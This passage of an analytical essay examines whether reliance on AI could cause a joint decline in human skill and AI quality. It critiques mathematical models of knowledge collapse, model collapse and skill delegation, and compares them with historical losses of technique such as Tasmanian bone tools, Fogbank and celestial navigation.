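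The evidence for a loss of variety is better, at least in the laboratory. Wang trained chains of GPT-2 models on each other's output, and the share of two-word combinations in their text that were distinct fell from 0.68 to 0.38. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that generated text tends to leave out rare content, so some variety is lost even before a second model learns from it.

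People can make this worse by choosing a low "temperature", the setting that determines how often a language model picks a less likely word. A low temperature makes the output more predictable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced old data with new, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. People who want dependable answers have good reason to prefer predictable text, but a later model can learn less from it.

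Schaeffer and colleagues think the loss of diversity is already a problem, and that alarm about total collapse has drawn attention away from it. They warn that this loss often does most harm to minority groups, whose language and circumstances appear less often in the data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) proposes using several different models, which may offer some protection. The reasoning is similar to the corncrake example. Ten models that learn from different material are less likely to leave out the same bird than ten copies of one model. The protection is weaker if they all learn from the same web.

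Answers can lack variety without any single answer being worse. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay topic may get an excellent suggestion, and every other student in the class may get the same one. The loss appears only when someone compares the essays. This loss matters for joint decline because people who all get the same answer are less likely to notice what it leaves out.

### Starting again from old text

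Shumailov and colleagues call the damage from model collapse irreversible, but they mean the damage to models that have already learned from bad data. A company that still has the original text can train a new model on it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading companies have collected large amounts of text from before AI writing became common. A new model can learn from a stored archive in months, while a society that has lost its doctors needs years to train new ones.

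Someone would still have to notice that the current models had got worse. Old text also gets out of date. Most of the experiments and calculations on model collapse measure how far models drift from a fixed set of original data, not what happens when the world changes. If a new drug turns out to have a dangerous side effect, an archive from 2022 won't mention it, and adding more copies of that archive won't help. People, or AI systems capable of it, have to observe the patients and record what happens to them.

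## Three mathematical models of decline

Three mathematical models from 2026 examine how relying on AI could lead to decline. In the first, people may stop adding to human knowledge, which has to keep growing as the world changes, if AI gives them good answers without the work. The second adds AI that gets worse as people do, and the third concerns skills that people lose by delegating. A model can show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. For two of these models, some of the published conclusions also don't follow from the equations.

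### Why people might stop adding to knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms. Working on a case adds to both, but the doctor does it for the specific knowledge, because one person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own decisions. AI advice in the model supplies only specific knowledge, so it gives the doctor less reason to learn and doesn't make up for the general knowledge that learning would have added.

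The model has four main quantities:

- X is the stock of general knowledge, measured as precision (one divided by the variance of people's errors);
- e is the effort that each person puts into learning;
- τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice, which is also a precision;
- I is the number of people who pool what they learn.

General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + λIe) + Σ²,

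where λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces. Σ² represents change in the world, such as new diseases and treatments, which makes old knowledge less accurate.

Suppose that Σ² is 1 and that people's effort adds 0.5 to X in each period. A stock of 0.5 then stays at 0.5, because 1/(0.5 + 0.5) + 1 = 2, and 1/2 = 0.5. If everyone stops learning, the stock falls to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5. After ten periods it is 1/12, and the chance of getting the general part of a decision right has dropped from 52% to 23%. Storing the old knowledge in an AI would not prevent this. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that AI models that inherited their predecessors' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) kept facts across generations, including facts that had since changed.

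People choose how much effort to make by weighing its benefit against its cost. With the less important constants set to 1, they stop at the point where

G(X) × g(σ⁻² + e + τ) = e^(1/s).

G(X) is the chance that people's general knowledge is good enough. The terms in brackets add up to their specific knowledge: what they already knew (σ⁻²), what they learn (e) and what the AI tells them (τ). The function g is the value of knowing slightly more, which shrinks as people know more. The right-hand side is the burden of a little more effort. The elasticity of effort, s, measures how strongly effort responds to reward.

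People put less effort into learning as AI improves, because they already know most of what they would have learned. They put in more effort when general knowledge increases, because specific facts are more useful to someone who understands them.

### When general knowledge can vanish

Knowledge can disappear altogether if s is above 4, but not if it is below 4. This threshold follows from the two equations. When general knowledge is scarce, maintaining half as much of it takes only about a quarter of the effort. But people with half as much general knowledge also gain less from learning, so they make less effort. If s is 2, they make half as much effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge grows back. If s is 6, they make an eighth as much, which is too little, and knowledge shrinks further.

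An elasticity of 4 is high. It means that if the reward for learning fell by 10%, people would cut their effort by about a third (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

If s is below 4, general knowledge settles at a single level, which falls gradually as AI improves. If s is above 4, there is a tipping point. With moderately accurate AI, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough of it, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises the minimum it needs to start with. Above a certain accuracy, every society loses all its general knowledge, however much it starts with. The long-run level drops suddenly to zero once AI passes this threshold, although the loss takes many periods.

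The AI never gets worse in this model, because τ is fixed. People still receive accurate advice about their own cases, but they no longer have the general knowledge to use it. The model therefore describes a collapse of human knowledge alone, which is closer to enfeeblement than to joint decline. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), an appraisal of the model, adds that the AI's advice would deteriorate too. This is plausible, but Acemoglu and colleagues' equations don't include it.

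### Why better AI first helps and then harms

People can end up worse off even without a tipping point. The table gives the model's solutions for an elasticity of 1, with I = 20, Σ² = 0.1, σ⁻² = 0.5 and λ = 1. A decision succeeds only if the person gets both the general and the specific parts right.

| Accuracy of AI (τ) | Effort compared with no AI | General part right | Specific part right | Both right |
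|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 98% | 63% | 61% |
| 2.6 | 14% | 89% | 92% | 82% |
| 5.5 | 2% | 68% | 99% | 67% |
| 7.5 | 0.5% | 52% | 99.5% | 52% |

At first, AI helps a great deal, because specific knowledge was the weak point and people lose little general knowledge. Later improvements in AI hardly help, because the specific part is already almost always right. But each further loss of general knowledge does more harm, because so little is left. With the most accurate AI in the table, people do worse than they did without AI, even counting the effort they save.

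MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". It also says that where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes knowledge without eliminating it. This is true at any fixed level of accuracy, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even below an elasticity of 4, people's welfare falls towards zero as accuracy rises without limit.

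These results depend heavily on the assumption that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, and that people must supply the general knowledge themselves. This is reasonable for a doctor interpreting test results, but less so for a driver, who can follow an instruction to turn left without knowing the road network. An AI that combines both kinds of knowledge and recommends an action could keep giving useful advice to people who understand very little. They would still be enfeebled, but their decisions would not fail for the reason given in the model.

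### Making AI less accurate, or sharing knowledge better

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator add noise to AI advice. If knowledge has already fallen too low, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely so that people have to learn for themselves. Once knowledge had recovered, the regulator would allow AI again but permanently cap its accuracy at the best level. A society with enough general knowledge could skip the first phase, although the Stone Center's summary presents both phases as necessary.

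The moratorium looks better in the model than it would be in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so welfare losses during a moratorium of any finite length don't count, even if it lasts a century. The moratorium also has to start in time, because if s is above 4 and knowledge has fallen below the minimum needed in a world without AI, people don't learn enough to rebuild it even when the regulator suppresses all AI advice.

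The cap would be hard to set safely. In a very large community, the best accuracy is s/(s + 1) of the accuracy that causes collapse. A tipping point exists only if s is above 4, so the best accuracy is always more than 80% of that threshold. A regulator who slightly overestimated the threshold could set the cap too high and cause a collapse.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could impose a cap. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country ahead in AI has little interest in an international limit. They accept that individual professions could restrict how people use AI advice, as some already do for other kinds of advice.

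They prefer Acemoglu and colleagues' other remedy, sharing human knowledge better through public forums, professional bodies, open repositories and universities. In the model, this always makes people better off and raises the accuracy of AI that society can tolerate. However, the tolerable accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of people who pool their knowledge. Once the community is large, each doubling of its size raises this accuracy by the same amount, so sharing would struggle to keep up with rapidly improving AI.

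### Grandmothers and other sources of knowledge

Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only for immediate gain. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies have overlapping generations. Anthropologists have found that roughly a third of adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age and still productive. Some argue that these women's help with raising and teaching the young shaped human evolution. Experienced people like these pass on and correct knowledge because they care about those who depend on them or about their reputation, and AI advice to novices doesn't remove that motive.

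In the earlier example, people's effort added 0.5 in each period and kept the stock at 0.5. If novices stopped learning and older experts added only a tenth as much, the stock would settle at 0.2 instead of falling to zero. Robbins wants senior practitioners in medicine, law and other fields to have jobs checking AI output over long periods, with the authority to turn the errors they find into new standards and training data.

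However, the older experts of 2060 can only come from today's novices. If AI discourages these novices from learning, there will eventually be fewer older experts too. The protection therefore lasts only if some young people continue to become experts.

Kallel and El Louadi's second objection is that AI can add to general knowledge. They mention AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures are available to all biologists. AI might also help a programmer turn a private fix into public documentation, so that less effort yields more shared knowledge.

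Acemoglu and colleagues include AI discoveries in an extension of their model, and knowledge then settles above zero. But they treat the discoveries as a fixed quantity, so when AI gives better advice, people learn less and the AI discovers no more than before. A real system that got better at giving advice would probably also get better at making discoveries, so the extension may understate how much of the lost knowledge AI would replace.

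A third objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on. Licensing, liability and pride in their work may keep doctors learning even when AI answers well. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that get AI at different times and recording how much each contributes to shared knowledge. This would be useful, but it would measure how effort responds to AI, while the critical value of 4 applies to how effort responds to its reward. Researchers would need to estimate the reward separately to tell whether a profession's elasticity was above or below 4.

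The same appraisal lists findings that would count against the model. One would be that people use the time they save to work on harder problems and share the results. Another would be that AI adds knowledge at least as fast as it discourages people from adding it.

### A model in which AI gets worse too

Wu and colleagues provide the only one of the three models in which the AI's own capability can fall. They follow people's cognitive ability (H), the quality of the data available for training (Q) and the capability of AI models (M). People hand over a share u of their thinking to AI, from 0 to 1. The rates of change are

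- change in H = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H
- change in Q = cH − dA + r_Q
- change in M = eQ − fS + r_M.

The letters a to f are positive constants. Wu and colleagues set the amount of AI-made content, A, to αuM and the synthetic data in training, S, to βA. The three r terms represent outside help from education, data curation and technical innovation.

In this model, people gain ability by thinking for themselves and lose it by relying on AI. Capable people improve the training data, while AI-generated content degrades it. Good data improves the AI models, but synthetic data harms them through model collapse.

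Wu and colleagues claim that this system has a tipping point. They say that a state with high capability is stable below a critical level of reliance, but above that level it becomes unstable and the system moves to a worse state. For any constant u, however, the equations are linear, meaning that they don't multiply the three quantities together or raise them to powers, and a linear system cannot have two separate equilibria that exchange stability. This one has a single equilibrium for every u above 0, and all three quantities return to it wherever they start.

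If every constant equals 1 and there is no outside help, the equilibrium is H = Q = (1 − u)/u and M = (1 − u)/u².

| Reliance (u) | Human ability (H) | Data quality (Q) | Model capability (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

In these equations, people and AI decline together smoothly as reliance grows. Wu and colleagues mark a threshold on a graph at the point of "maximal gradient change" in the curve for Q. But that curve is one constant divided by u, plus another constant, so its gradient changes fastest at the lowest level of reliance shown, wherever the graph begins, and it has no critical point in the middle.

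The decline is also reversible. If reliance drops from 0.8 back to 0.2, all three quantities return to their former levels. Human ability recovers more slowly than it fell, because H changes at a speed proportional to reliance, u, which is lower during the recovery. People lose half of the difference between the two levels in 0.9 units of time and take 3.5 to regain it. A society that relied heavily on AI for a few years could therefore have reduced ability for longer than that, but not permanently.

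### The strange effect of innovation

Wu and colleagues recommend all three kinds of outside help, including innovation that makes models more robust, but their equations support only the first two. The next table sets u at 0.5 and adds 0.5 of each kind of help in turn.

| Help | Human ability (H) | Data quality (Q) | Model capability (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Education | 2 | 2 | 4 |
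| Data curation | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Innovation | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Innovation makes the models better for a while. But better models produce more AI content, which lowers data quality until the models are no more capable than before.

This result comes from treating all AI-made content as harmful, however good it is. Under this assumption, a correct, checked proof spoils the data just as nonsense does, and a more capable AI model does more damage because it produces more. In practice, AI companies can train on the output that passes a test and discard the rest, which is one reason coding models improved while programmers published less. A better version of the mathematical model would make the harm from AI content depend on its quality and on how well people or machines check it.

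Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, come closer to this. In their model, people can do a task themselves, use AI or do nothing, and AI deteriorates if its output feeds back into training. The effect on welfare depends on how much people gain from doing the task without AI and on the severity of the collapse. That severity depends on how strongly AI content affects later models, which varies between fields, so AI could deteriorate in one field and not in another.

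A model like Wu and colleagues' could have a real tipping point if reliance changed with ability. People who can't do a task are more likely to hand it to AI, and then get less practice. Suppose, for illustration, that reliance is u = 1/(1 + H²), with the constants still at 1. People with an ability of 2 hand over 20% of their thinking and improve by 0.4 per unit of time. People with an ability of 0.5 hand over 80% and get worse by 0.2. Ability stays the same at exactly 1, but two societies that start just above and just below that level move further apart.

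*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) examines this kind of feedback, in which skill and reliance change together. In its model, a boundary separates starting points that lead to continued learning from those that lead to lasting loss of skill. More capable AI increases the range of starting points that lead to lasting loss, even though its help appears beneficial for longer.

### When delegation becomes a trap

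Park and colleagues also let reliance respond to skill. They use H for skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D for the share of tasks that people delegate. K is the capability of the AI on the same scale as skill, and it stays fixed. The equations are

- change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD
- change in D = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster when they already have some skill. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets them start learning with no skill at all. Delegation grows at a speed set by γ when AI is more capable than people. It also grows when others delegate, through social pressure, δ.

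If K is below 1, meaning that AI is less capable than a fully competent person, the equations have two stable outcomes. Either people keep full skill and delegate nothing, or they lose all skill and delegate everything. The first outcome stops being stable only when K reaches 1.

The threshold of 0.85 comes instead from a simulation of 100 people with random variation. Average skill stays above 0.80 when K is 0.80 or less, but falls to 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues call this an "enrichment paradox", after a finding in ecology that giving a prey species more food can destabilise its balance with its predators. They attribute the early collapse to random variation, which pushes people across the boundary into dependence before K reaches 1.

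The result also depends on where people start. Everyone in the simulation begins with about 80% of full skill and delegates about 10% of tasks. When Park and colleagues solve the equations without random variation for people who begin with 95% of full skill and delegate 2% of tasks, skill stays close to full for every K below 1. The threshold of 0.85 therefore describes a particular simulated population, and a profession with better-trained members could have a higher one. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, because the available data can help estimate how fast people forget but can't show whether a threshold exists.

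Some of those data come from the pilot and colonoscopy studies. Others are school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, which Park and colleagues relate to the spread of the internet. The model fits the scores well with only three adjustable numbers. But no country's scores collapsed, and almost all of the period came before modern AI, so the good fit is weak evidence about what happens when AI approaches human ability.

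### Could people get their skills back?

Park and colleagues argue that the loss is practically irreversible. They write that a society that delegated for a decade "would require centuries" of practice without AI to recover. With α at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, they estimate that people who have no skill when they stop delegating need about 2,000 units of time to reach half of full skill.

Their equation gives a much shorter time. If D is zero, the forgetting term disappears and

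change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

Skill then rises from 0 to one half in about 4.6/α, or 92 units of time. The estimate of 2,000 is 1/(αε), or 100/α, which assumes that learning stays at its very slow initial speed. Even at that speed, people would reach one half in only 1,000 units. Learning in fact accelerates, because each bit of skill makes the next easier to learn.

The same paper elsewhere gives a recovery time of 77.8 units. That figure agrees with the equation if people begin with 1% of full skill, and it contradicts the claim about centuries. At the paper's rates, skill falls from 100% to 1% after 153 units of complete delegation. Once delegation ends, people return to 90% in 121 units, less time than the decline took.

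The trap in the equations is that delegation stays at 1. People who delegate everything get no practice, and nothing in the equation for D makes them stop delegating, even if K falls to zero. At that point the machine no longer does anything, but the social pressure δ keeps people delegating to it because everyone else does.

That makes more sense for a machine that gets slightly worse each year than for one that has stopped completely, since people can't hand tasks to a stopped machine. Forster's Vashti keeps listening to spoiled music partly because everyone around her accepts the Machine. This social pressure could keep a society dependent during a slow decline, while a sudden breakdown would end the dependence but cause great harm.

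### What an AI's exam scores can't measure

Park and colleagues estimate K as their ratio of AI to expert scores on four tests, which was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023. By their account, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. But one reanalysis suggests that GPT-4 did worse on the bar exam than OpenAI first reported. If so, its K falls to 0.83, which is below the threshold.

More recent AI creates a larger problem because K cannot exceed 1 on any test. GPT-4.1 had already reached that limit on two of the four tests by April 2025, and later models would push the average to 1 or very near it. At that level, the equations predict that people will lose all their skill unless something the equations leave out prevents it. But an AI model that only just matches experts on exam questions would get the same K as one that can do their whole job.

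Neither number measures how much of a job people will delegate. Programmers still have to review, test and release code when AI writes it, and a hospital may forbid doctors from delegating a diagnosis. Cost, legal responsibility and trust also affect the decision. The four tests measure how AI answers questions, so they are a poor substitute for K even when the scores are up to date. Having AI and experienced workers complete the same real tasks from start to finish would give a better estimate.

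Park and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They explain that calculators are safe despite being excellent at arithmetic, because arithmetic is a tiny share of what people do. But they include this "scope" of a technology only as a setting in their simulation, not in their equations, and they assume that AI can do 70% of the cognitive tasks in professional work.

### How much practice is enough?

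The paper's best-known recommendation is that people should do 20% of their tasks without AI, roughly one day a week. Its introduction claims that this preserves "the majority of human capability". The results are less encouraging. With K at 0.9, average skill in the simulation is

- 0.159 without required practice;
- 0.218 with 10%;
- 0.305 with 20%;
- 0.418 with 30%;
- 0.528 with 40%.

People who do 20% of their tasks without AI have 92% more skill than they otherwise would, but still less than a third of full skill. This is just above 0.3, the level that Park and colleagues elsewhere treat as the threshold for collapse. To keep more than half of their skill, people would have to do about 40% of their tasks without AI.

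AI breakdowns have a similar effect, because they force people to practise. When the AI fails in 25% of periods, average skill is 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never fails. Park and colleagues conclude that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable. This conclusion holds for skill, but a hospital can get the same practice from planned exercises without exposing patients to random failures.

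*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that enough practice during AI-assisted work can remove the trap. The system then no longer has two stable outcomes, so a temporary rise in reliance can't leave people stuck. The paper also notes that some kinds of AI assistance could improve people's unaided skill by teaching them. A policy of having AI make people attempt a problem before it answers might therefore protect skills with fewer drawbacks than banning AI for two days a week.

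People might also use the time they save to learn something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version of their model. If AI does only the first skill, people can put the time into the second and end up slightly more capable overall, but if AI becomes good at both, they lose both. The model doesn't allow for new kinds of work that people could learn instead.

### Permanent loss and declining AI

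The three models support different parts of the scenario.

| | Acemoglu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people lose** | The effort to learn, then general knowledge | Cognitive ability | Skill at delegated tasks |
| **Does AI get worse?** | No | Yes | No |
| **Is there a tipping point?** | Yes, if effort is very responsive to reward | Not while reliance is constant | Yes, but its position depends on the starting point |
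| **Can people recover?** | Not if knowledge falls below a minimum | Yes, if they rely less on AI | Yes, if they stop delegating |

Wu and colleagues' equations show how people and AI could each make the other worse without anyone wanting it and without a sudden failure. But the same equations allow a full recovery. Permanent loss appears only in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where AI's accuracy stays constant, and only if people respond very strongly to incentives and neither older experts nor AI adds any knowledge. None of the three models includes both declining AI and a loss that people can't reverse.

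The three models don't show that joint decline is likely. Nobody has measured the elasticity in the first model or the constants in the second, and exam scores don't establish K in the third. All three also leave out physical upkeep, so they can't describe a society that forgets how to repair its power stations.

In Park and colleagues' model, the speed of recovery depends on how much people retain when their skill is almost gone. Raising this retained amount, ε, from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. They associate the low value of ε with institutions that have lost a skill and the high value with individuals who still remember part of it. They recommend maintaining the training programmes, documents and apprenticeships from which people could relearn.

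## Techniques that were lost, and whether they came back

Park and colleagues' advice to keep documents and apprenticeships assumes that people can relearn a skill if enough of it survives. Societies have lost techniques before, and the outcomes are some of the best evidence on whether joint decline could be permanent. Tasmanians stopped making certain tools and apparently never started again. The United States took eight years to relearn how to make a secret material for nuclear warheads. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars but later resumed the training. AI played no part in any of these cases, and only the Navy had replaced a skill with a machine.

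### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from the Australian mainland about 34,000 years ago. The rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and they remained isolated until Europeans arrived. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argues that this isolation caused them to lose many of their more complex tools.

When Europeans came, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and multipronged fishing spears. The Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools, but they once made tools from bone. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 500 years later. People may have used them to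 make warm clothing, since the Tasmanians Europeans met wore only loose wallaby skins and grease or ochre, despite the cool climate.

Fish bones also disappear from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago. European visitors reported that Tasmanians were amazed at how many fish the Europeans caught and disgusted at the idea of eating them. One archaeologist has suggested that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich points out that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, but says his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

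### Why a small population might lose a skill

Henrich's explanation doesn't require the Tasmanians to have been any less intelligent than other people. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

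−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short, β how much copies vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the curve Henrich uses for copying errors.

Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. On average, learners end up 6.42 points below the person they copy, while the best of N people is ln N points above the group's average. In a group of 1,000, the best person is 6.91 points above average, so average skill rises by 0.49, but in a group of 400 the lead is only 5.99 points, and average skill falls by 0.43. Average skill stays the same when N = e^(α/β − 0.577), or about 616 people.

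A skill that is harder to copy has a higher ratio of α to β and needs more learners:

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He excludes children and counts only one sex for each skill, because men and women did different work. This leaves about 1,000 learners per skill, or 800 without older people. On these figures, the Tasmanians could have kept a skill with an α/β ratio of 7 but not one with a ratio of 8. This would explain why their stone tools became slightly finer while other tools disappeared. But nobody had measured α or β for any real tool, so the model couldn't predict which tools they would lose.

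The model also explains why a lost skill might not return. A gifted person may reinvent the barbed spear, but the people who copy it make slightly worse ones, and after a few generations the spear is gone again. The skill stays lost as long as there are too few learners, but it can return if the group grows, meets other groups or finds an easier way to pass it on, such as writing it down.

N is the number of learners, which can be much smaller than the population. A country of 300 million people may have only a few hundred who are learning to run a power grid by hand. If AI took over the work and half of them trained for something else, the country could in principle lose the skill even if its population didn't shrink. Manuals and training courses would make this less likely than in Tasmania, because they reduce copying errors.

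### Did the Tasmanians really lose complex skills?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and Henrich's account of Tasmania. They say bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A person could make one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also say Tasmanians had seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull. If Tasmanians dropped an easy skill and kept harder ones, a shortage of good teachers is a poor explanation for the loss.

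Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model depends on people copying the most skilled person. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where people learn only from a parent or only copy the most common behaviour, population size makes no difference. People can also make up for a shortage of gifted teachers by practising more. Even if they get worse at a skill, they may not abandon it. In Vaesen and colleagues' example, a group that used to catch 100 fish a day with nets and now catches 90 might keep using nets, especially if it has fewer people to feed.

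Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply, say that the objection about copying is an old one, which Dwight Read had raised in 2006 and Henrich had answered. The original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole change in skill is multiplied by p:

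p × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

Decline is then slower, but it begins at the same group size unless p is zero. Henrich and colleagues argue that p is rarely zero. They cite evidence that people first learn from their parents and then copy someone better if they can find one. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. This is a good response to the claim that parental teaching undermines the model, but it doesn't address extra practice or the group that carries on with 90 fish.

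The two sides also disagree about tests in other societies. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two found that population size mattered. Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies used census figures, while the model concerns the number of people who share information, which can be large even for a small group if it often meets its neighbours. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to test until someone measures the contacts between groups. Henrich and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept or developed more complex skills.

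Their reply leaves the Tasmanian archaeology to a separate paper because it needs a detailed review of the evidence. They add that the theory hardly depends on Tasmania, which is one example among many. The archaeology matters a great deal, though, for whether techniques are lost permanently. Bone tools vanished from Tasmania for more than 3,000 years, but it isn't clear whether people could no longer make them or no longer wanted them. Even if Henrich is right that the skill was lost, it wasn't lost worldwide, since people 200 kilometres to the north still had bone tools. Henrich also notes that European practices spread rapidly among Tasmanians once they had someone to learn from.

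People on other islands lost skills more recently. Henrich cites W. H. R. Rivers, who reported in 1912 that people in the Torres Islands in the Pacific had only flimsy bamboo catamarans, although their ancestors must have arrived in better boats. In the neighbouring Banks Islands, people lost the skill of making canoes and went without them for a time. By the middle of the nineteenth century, islanders on the largest island were learning to build them again, but the new canoes were cruder than the old ones and couldn't travel beyond the local islands. Henrich accepts that Rivers's evidence is too thin to support any particular theory, but it suggests that a small community can begin to recover a skill and still fall well short of what people could once do.

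### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it after the 1980s and tore down most of the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a submarine warhead, and needed more Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

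NNSA saw the danger and planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, experiment in a small surviving pilot plant, and develop a substitute in case Fogbank proved too difficult. It carried out little of this on time. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the money went to other weapons, and resumed only in 2004. The agency dropped the substitute because it was confident that it could make something it had made before, although it had warned against that assumption in its own review of an earlier warhead programme.

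In March 2007, the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems;
- $23 million to develop the substitute after all;
- $24 million to keep the plant that assembles the warheads on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

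Staff finally restored production after discovering that the new Fogbank was too pure. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design the warheads. Staff had rebuilt the process from historical records, but the new material lacked one of the original impurities, which the warheads needed to work. They changed the process to put it back, and NNSA recertified the process in 2008.

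The staff could recreate most of the process from the records, but evidently couldn't learn from them that the impurity mattered. An experienced worker might not have known either. People can follow a working recipe without knowing why it works, and the gap in their knowledge shows up only when someone changes the equipment or ingredients. The staff who relearned the process had to understand it better than someone who only followed the recipe would.

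NNSA denies that it ever forgot how to make Fogbank. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blames the difficulty of starting a new plant after experienced staff had retired. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, and the Los Alamos article, whose title appears in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, was called "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Still, lost knowledge doesn't explain the whole delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and management mattered at least as much, and GAO's account supports this. The delay in opening the plant was by itself almost exactly as long as the overall delay.

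The recovery depended on much more than the old records. NNSA still had a pilot plant, working laboratories and scientists who could tell that a batch was wrong, and it could call on commercial companies for help. Computer models had also improved enough since 2001 to make researchers more confident in a substitute, so the warhead programme might have survived even if nobody had ever made Fogbank again.

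### Celestial navigation

To find a ship's position from the sky, a navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the position of the sun or star at that moment, and a calculation places the ship somewhere on a line on the chart. A second sighting gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. This takes practice and is usually accurate to within a mile or two, while satellite navigation is far more accurate and requires almost no skill.

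The US Naval Academy dropped its celestial navigation course in 1998 and brought it back in the 2015–16 academic year. The Navy had become more worried that an enemy could jam or fake satellite navigation signals, or hack the system. Sextants would still work because they don't use those signals.

Teachers of celestial navigation were easy to find. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching it because students needed it to pass their licensing exams. Navy officers who had trained before 1998 had learned it too, and the almanacs and textbooks were still in print, so the Navy didn't have to work anything out again.

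Of the three cases, this one most resembles the human half of joint decline, because an excellent machine had taken over the work. It was also the easiest recovery, because only one institution had stopped teaching the skill while the rest of the world kept it, and that institution started teaching it again while the machine still worked. If a navy waited until its satellites failed, it would have to teach its officers during an emergency.

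### What made recovery possible

Four conditions seem to matter for recovering a lost technique: usable records, people who still have the skill, an outside group to learn from, and a reason to want the skill back.

| | Tasmanian bone tools | Fogbank | Celestial navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surviving practitioners** | None, eventually | Almost none still at the agency | Many older officers |
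| **Written records** | None | Incomplete | Complete and in print |
| **Outside group with the skill** | Mainland Australians, but out of reach | None in public view, though outside experts could help | The Merchant Marine Academy |
| **Reason to recover it** | Unclear | Strong, because the warheads needed it | Fear of attacks on satellite navigation |
| **Result** | No recovery before Europeans arrived | Production restored in 2008, eight years after the decision | Course restored after 17 years |

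Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and the table can't include skills that left no trace. But the Fogbank case suggests that people can recover a technique without much help from its former practitioners if they have some records, plenty of related knowledge and a strong reason to try.

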